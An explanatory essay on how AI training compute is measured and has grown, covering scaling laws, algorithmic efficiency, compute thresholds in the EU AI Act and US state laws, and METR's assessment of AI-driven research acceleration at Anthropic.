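Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Its *Trends in AI* puts the total increase at about 10,000-fold. The stock of chips has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year.

Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips if runs last longer, use a larger share of the world's chips, or get more operations out of each chip. Training compute grows 5 times a year and training times about 1.4 times, which leaves a factor of 5 / 1.4, or 3.6. Growth in the stock of chips accounts for a factor of 2.6, so about 1.4 remains. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can supply some of that, but only once. Utilisation seems to have risen slightly, though Epoch AI has figures for only 22 models. The rest has to come from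 runs using a larger share of the world's chips.

Training times cannot keep growing, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date and uses the technology available on the day it starts. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year and that a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing, for a combined improvement of 4.05 times. What a run of T years achieves is then proportional to

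T × 4.05^(−T),

which is greatest when T = 1/ln(4.05), or about 8.6 months. An 18-month run would achieve only 70% as much. With uncertainty in the inputs, Epoch AI puts the best length between 6.1 and 14.2 months. On current trends the largest runs will reach the limit in about May 2027, though the interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers can soften the limit by adding new chips partway through a run.

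After that, 5-fold growth would have to come almost entirely from using more computing power at once. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026), it was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. These were Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 250,000 H100s, or 0.6% of the world's stock, so runs still have room to grow. If runs grow 5-fold a year and the stock 2.6-fold, that share nearly doubles every year and reaches about 8% after four years. A single run would then need almost as large a share of the world's chips as OpenAI used for everything in 2025.

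Developers can postpone this by using a larger share of the world's chips, but not for long. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's total triples. Their share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. For their capacity to keep quadrupling each year after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

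### The largest known run

Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, estimates Astra's training compute at nearly 10^27 FLOP. That makes it the largest known run, at about twice the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI gives for SpaceXAI's Grok 4 and more than 50 million times the 1.8 × 10^19 used for GPT-1 in 2018. OpenAI has not published the total, but the estimate is consistent with the hardware. A cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would take about 117 days to perform 10^27 FLOP.

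The record has recently grown much more slowly than 5-fold a year. GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, so the record grew about 3-fold a year over the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra. Grok 3 reached an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and the record has only about doubled since. The 5-fold trend is based on the five largest models at any time, not just the record holder, but Epoch AI has little data on the leading companies' models after early 2025. There may be larger training runs that nobody outside the companies has identified.

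Some evidence also points to a real pause. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had found better uses for its chips than a larger initial run. OpenAI probably still spent more in total on developing GPT-5, since its research compute budget was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

### Computation that is hard to count

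The formula of six operations per parameter for each token was designed for models that learn by predicting existing text. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token. If a model writes ten attempts and learns from one, each token it learns from requires about 26 operations per parameter (10 × 2 for writing and 6 for learning), rather than the 6 in the usual formula.

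The hardware method, by contrast, overestimates compute at this stage if it assumes 40% utilization, because chips run less efficiently when a model writes text than when it learns from it. Denain and Wu give 5–20% in their article's main text and 1–10% in its appendix. At 10%, the example of 100,000 H100s over 90 days comes to 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP, a quarter of the estimate at 40%.

Synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, raises the question of whether to count the compute used to write it as part of the training run. A model with 100 billion parameters performs about 2 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, and training a model of the same size on them takes another 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Leaving out the compute used for writing makes the total a quarter too low.

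In distillation, developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one, so the new model benefits from computation that is not counted in its own training total. Anthropic said that MiniMax had collected more than 13 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude for this purpose. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a model was trained this way, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no larger or more expensive model was involved in training Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

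Models can also help with training by supervising it. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Astra was the first OpenAI model for which other models did much of the supervision. Failed runs are easier to classify, since Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts only the final version of a model. A developer who succeeds on the third attempt therefore has the same total as one who succeeds on the first.

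Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses to answer. At two operations per parameter per token, answering has used as much computation as training when the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, that is 47 trillion tokens. A model that reasons at length before answering reaches that total after fewer answers.

### Why laws count FLOP

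Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for frontier models at 10^26 FLOP. The 100,000 H100s in the example would pass the European threshold in about three days and the state threshold in 29.

Legislators chose training compute largely because a developer can calculate it before a run starts, from the size of the model and the amount of data, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because reaching it is expensive. At 40% utilisation and Denain and Wu's range of prices, chip rental costs $11–21 million for 10^25 FLOP and $105–211 million for 10^26. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that outsiders can check the figure against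 a developer's hardware. They recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the filter selects the wrong models. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker pointed out that small models regularly outperform older, larger ones, and that developers can improve a model after training by giving it tools or more time to reason. A fixed threshold is therefore a weak indicator of risk and soon goes out of date. Hooker proposed adjusting thresholds to the models released each year and combining them with other measures of risk.

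Later events support much of this criticism. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but probably used less training compute. The fixed thresholds have also become outdated quickly. At fivefold growth a year, the compute used in the largest training runs grows tenfold in 17 months. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and could not confidently rule out another 22. It projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030.

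Defenders of the compute threshold have mostly responded by claiming less for it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) again treats compute as an initial filter, to be followed by tests of the model itself. The laws also allow for some of the threshold's failures. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk and can change the number. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A threshold that changed over time would stay useful for longer, but it would lose part of the main advantage of counting FLOP, because developers planning a training run could not be sure what the threshold would be when the run ended.

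The filter works best for a developer who trains a very large model from scratch, and worst for one who distils a capable model from another developer's using little compute. How much that matters depends partly on which computation the law counts. The AI Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, and California's definition counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model's legal total can be higher than Epoch AI's estimate.

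Regulators also depend on developers for training compute figures. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of GPT-4's training compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI instead recorded 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, because it outperformed an earlier model for which Inflection had reported that amount.

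## From training compute to AI capability

Lawmakers and forecasters use training compute as a rough guide to what a model can do. Scaling laws link the two by describing how a model improves with more compute. Better training methods also affect this link, because they give the same result with fewer operations.

### Scaling laws

Developers test a language model by measuring how well it predicts the next token in text it has not seen. Its prediction error, called the loss, is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. If developers increase the model's size and its training data in the right proportions, the loss follows a power law:

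loss = floor + k × compute^(−a)

The floor is the error that no amount of compute can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The constants k and a come from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used a floor of 1.9 and measured the exponent a at 0.093. With that exponent, halving the distance to the floor, from a loss of 3.9 to 2.9, takes 2^(1/0.093), or about 1,700, times as much compute. Halving it again, to 2.4, takes another 1,700 times as much. An earlier team that used different data and a different way of splitting text into tokens found an exponent of 0.154, which makes the factor about 90.

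Loss is an imperfect measure of useful ability. It averages over all tokens, including many that require little skill, while a test shows progress only on questions near the limit of what the model can do. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects. After they adjusted for developer and release date, ten times as much training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That would raise a score of 5% to 10%, a score of 50% to 69%, and a score of 95% to 98%.

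### Effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Forecasters combine it with physical compute:

effective compute = physical FLOP × efficiency gain

Suppose a developer trained last year's model with 10^25 FLOP. This year's model uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and better methods need only a third as much compute for the same result. Effective compute has grown by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12, so the new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's methods and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the extra compute accounts for 56% of the gain and the better methods for 44%.

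The difficulty is that nobody trained last year's methods with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing a fixed target and recording how much compute each new method needs to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute, which means efficiency improved by about 72% a year. They thought this figure might greatly understate progress, because it leaves out tasks that no earlier method could do with a realistic amount of compute.

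For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published results. It estimated that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, and forecasters usually quote its rate as about threefold a year. This kind of estimate is a residual, meaning that any improvement not explained by growth in compute and data is attributed to better methods. If the fit underestimates how much extra data helps, it overestimates algorithmic progress.

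Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found signs of this error and made a preliminary estimate that the rate was about nine times too high. Because the rate is logarithmic, dividing it by nine would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to about threefold over the whole period. That correction is probably too large, because Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain even in very small models.

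### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain by testing improvements one at a time on small models. They varied components such as the method for updating the weights and the way the model represents word order. Most changes saved less than half of the compute. Because the improvements overlapped, their combined gain was 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

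Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help more as training runs grow. One is the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one token at a time, to Transformers, which can compare many tokens at once. A Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The other is a better balance between model size and data. Early scaling laws had led developers to build models that were too large for the amount of text they trained on.

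Extrapolated to a typical notable model of 2023, which used about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the gains are:

| Change | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes included | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The exact figures are uncertain, because the largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters and a small error in an exponent grows over such a long extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had also tested for changes in the exponents and concluded that they were negligible. But it compared historical models that differed in many ways, whereas Gundlach and colleagues trained their models under controlled conditions. Their experiments support the claim that gains depend on scale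 more strongly than they support the factor of 352.

If gains do depend on scale, effective compute is no longer a simple product. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

With A = 100 and T = 10, capability is 100. Improving the algorithms tenfold, to A = 1,000, leaves capability at 100 because there is too little compute to take advantage of them. Raising T to 100 then lifts capability to 10,000, but the original algorithms would have reached the same level, so the tenfold improvement still has made no difference. Real methods are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, but the example shows how a breakthrough might have little effect until training runs grow.

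The measured rate of progress also depends on which design is used as the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. They assume it halves the compute an ordinary Transformer needs, at any scale. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer therefore stays at a factor of two as training runs grow, while its advantage over an LSTM rises by about 63% a year, even without new inventions.

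### Capability scores compared with compute

A single benchmark covers too narrow a range of difficulty to track AI models over many years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines many benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) fitted the statistical model behind the index to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. The statistical model gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%, and its predicted score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases. The published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

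The calculation of the scores does not use training compute, so scores and compute can be compared. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The compute figures are estimates, most of them calculated as six operations per parameter for each token.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 8 × 10^22 | 94 |
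| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 103 |
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8 × 10^23 | 114 |
| PaLM 540B | April 2022 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 115 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 7 × 10^23 | 115 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 8 × 10^23 | 131 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 139 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |

Within a family, models trained with more compute are usually more capable. Meta trained the Llama 2 models with similar methods on the same amount of text. The largest used ten times as much compute as the smallest and scored 19 points higher, but a 34-billion-parameter version scored slightly below the 13-billion one.

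Compute predicts capability much less well across model families. Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 were each trained with 7 to 8 × 10^23 FLOP, but Phi-4 scored 17 points higher than Llama 2 70B. Phi-4 also roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 45 times as much compute. Their uncertainty intervals, 122 to 133 and 115 to 131, overlap too much to show which was better. Phi-4's total also understates the compute behind it, because Microsoft trained it largely on text written by other models, and the total excludes the compute used to train those models.

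Mertens and colleagues found a similar contrast. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of the highest-scoring models to training compute, which by their estimate grew about 5,000-fold at the frontier between early 2023 and early 2025. Methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold over about the same period. The 5,000-fold figure looks too high. If GPT-4.5, their best later model, had used 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, their best early one, it would have taken about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times the estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in the table above. But even if compute grew only 500-fold, that growth would be about three times as large as the shared efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale.

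Methods mattered more below the frontier. The compute a major developer needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guesses, fell 50-fold. Even within one company, models near the top of the efficiency range got the same result with about 41 times less compute than models near the bottom. Some of that gap may reflect training for particular tasks.

Matching an existing model is easier than building the first one, because a developer can train on the existing model's answers and already knows the goal is possible. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the compute needed to match a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025. Its results for individual capability levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. Later models may also score better partly because developers trained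 them for the tests. The post's overall guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Even if that is right, replacing 3 with 20 in the formula for effective compute would exaggerate progress at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to learn from.

### Reasoning and reinforcement learning

Grok 4 scored about nine points more than Grok 3 with only slightly more estimated training compute. A major difference was that Grok 4 reasons at length before it answers, an ability that developers improve with reinforcement learning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models improved performance as much as using about ten times the compute in the initial training on text would, though reasoning models use more computation for each answer.

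*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, late 2025) reported that recent gains in AI capability had come largely without bigger training runs. Between December 2024 and October 2025, for example, the best score on a set of PhD-level science questions rose from about 75% to 85%.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that, on three of four measures, capabilities improved two to three times as fast among reasoning models as among other models, in addition to a one-off jump. Those three measures were the ECI, a mathematics index, and the length of the software tasks that models can complete. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration. The first three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers automatically and so provide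 the feedback that reinforcement learning needs. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

A total in FLOP can hide a large change in how developers use compute. Suppose a training run devotes 99 units of compute to predicting text and 1 to reinforcement learning:

| Reinforcement learning | Total compute | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | |
| 10 | 109 | 9% |
| 100 | 199 | 83% |
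| 1,000 | 1,099 | 452% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute barely changes total training compute, but the third makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons* argues that if growth in reinforcement learning caused the recent acceleration, progress may slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of training compute. On this view, compute still drives progress, but a training run's total compute is the wrong measure to track.

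### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied these questions inside Anthropic for 11 weeks from August 2026. It examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. METR published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

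METR roughly estimates that Anthropic's use of AI in its research accounts for 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. AI mostly assisted the researchers rather than working independently. Staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company equally.

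The estimate could be too high, because the index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check and Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress. Outsiders cannot judge this well, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the details would risk giving other companies a roadmap for faster progress.

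A count of chips would have shown that Anthropic's capacity was large and growing, but not that progress had doubled in speed. Suppose physical compute had been growing 5-fold a year and efficiency 3-fold, so that effective compute grew 15-fold. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress doubles in speed when effective compute grows 15², or 225-fold, a year. With physical compute still growing 5-fold, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold. A forecaster who extended the old trend in effective compute would have predicted only half of the year's progress.

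Chip counts help estimate how many AI assistants a company could run, but they do not show how the company divides its chips between training, customers and research. For example, Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. The number of chips grew far more slowly.

Public models also give an incomplete picture. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adding newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration at Anthropic from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Mowshowitz thought that with public models alone, one could still argue for a one-time jump rather than a lasting change of pace.

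### Compute or ideas

Researchers who consider compute the main driver of progress can accept that better methods matter. They point out that developers find those methods through experiments, which use most research compute, and that some methods show their value only in large runs. AI assistants also add to the demand for chips. On this view, even the acceleration at Anthropic depended on compute, although training runs did not grow any faster. Mertens and colleagues' results support this view for the best models, and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that limits on compute would also slow the discovery of better algorithms.

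The opposing view is that ideas, data and organisation also have a large effect, apart from compute. Companies with similar resources can get very different results. Epoch AI estimates, for example, that Meta's AI lab and Anthropic used similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025. Yet Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored 133 on the ECI, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two months earlier, scored 142. This comparison is only suggestive, because the compute estimates are for a later date and Meta may have used its chips for other work.

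*My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for 60–80% of AI progress, but it also treats compute for experiments as an input to those algorithms. The two sides therefore disagree partly about what counts as a contribution of compute. They also disagree about whether researchers with good ideas could keep improving models if their supply of chips stopped growing. There is little historical evidence on this because compute, research staff and data have grown together.

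Training models with old methods at modern scale would separate some of these effects. Suppose new methods need a third as much compute as old ones in a run of 10^22 FLOP. If the ratio is still a third at 10^26 FLOP, the gain does not depend on scale. If it has fallen to a thirtieth, most of the gain at the larger size exists only because developers can afford runs that large. Such tests are rare partly because a 10^26 FLOP run with outdated methods would cost more than $100 million in chip rental.

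That test would not show what led to the new methods. To find out, a company could give comparable research teams different amounts of compute for experiments and measure how much each team improves efficiency. If teams with a tenth of the chips improved it nearly as much, that would suggest ideas matter more than compute. A slowdown in chip supply would be a rougher test, because companies could still learn from one another's earlier work.

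Developers already have some of the necessary records. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of the data it saw at Anthropic, which included past gains in algorithmic efficiency, compute use by area, staff numbers and which of the staff had contributed to progress. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. If Anthropic's models keep improving at twice the old rate while its compute for both training and experiments grows no faster than before, that would be strong evidence that research can speed up without a matching increase in chips.
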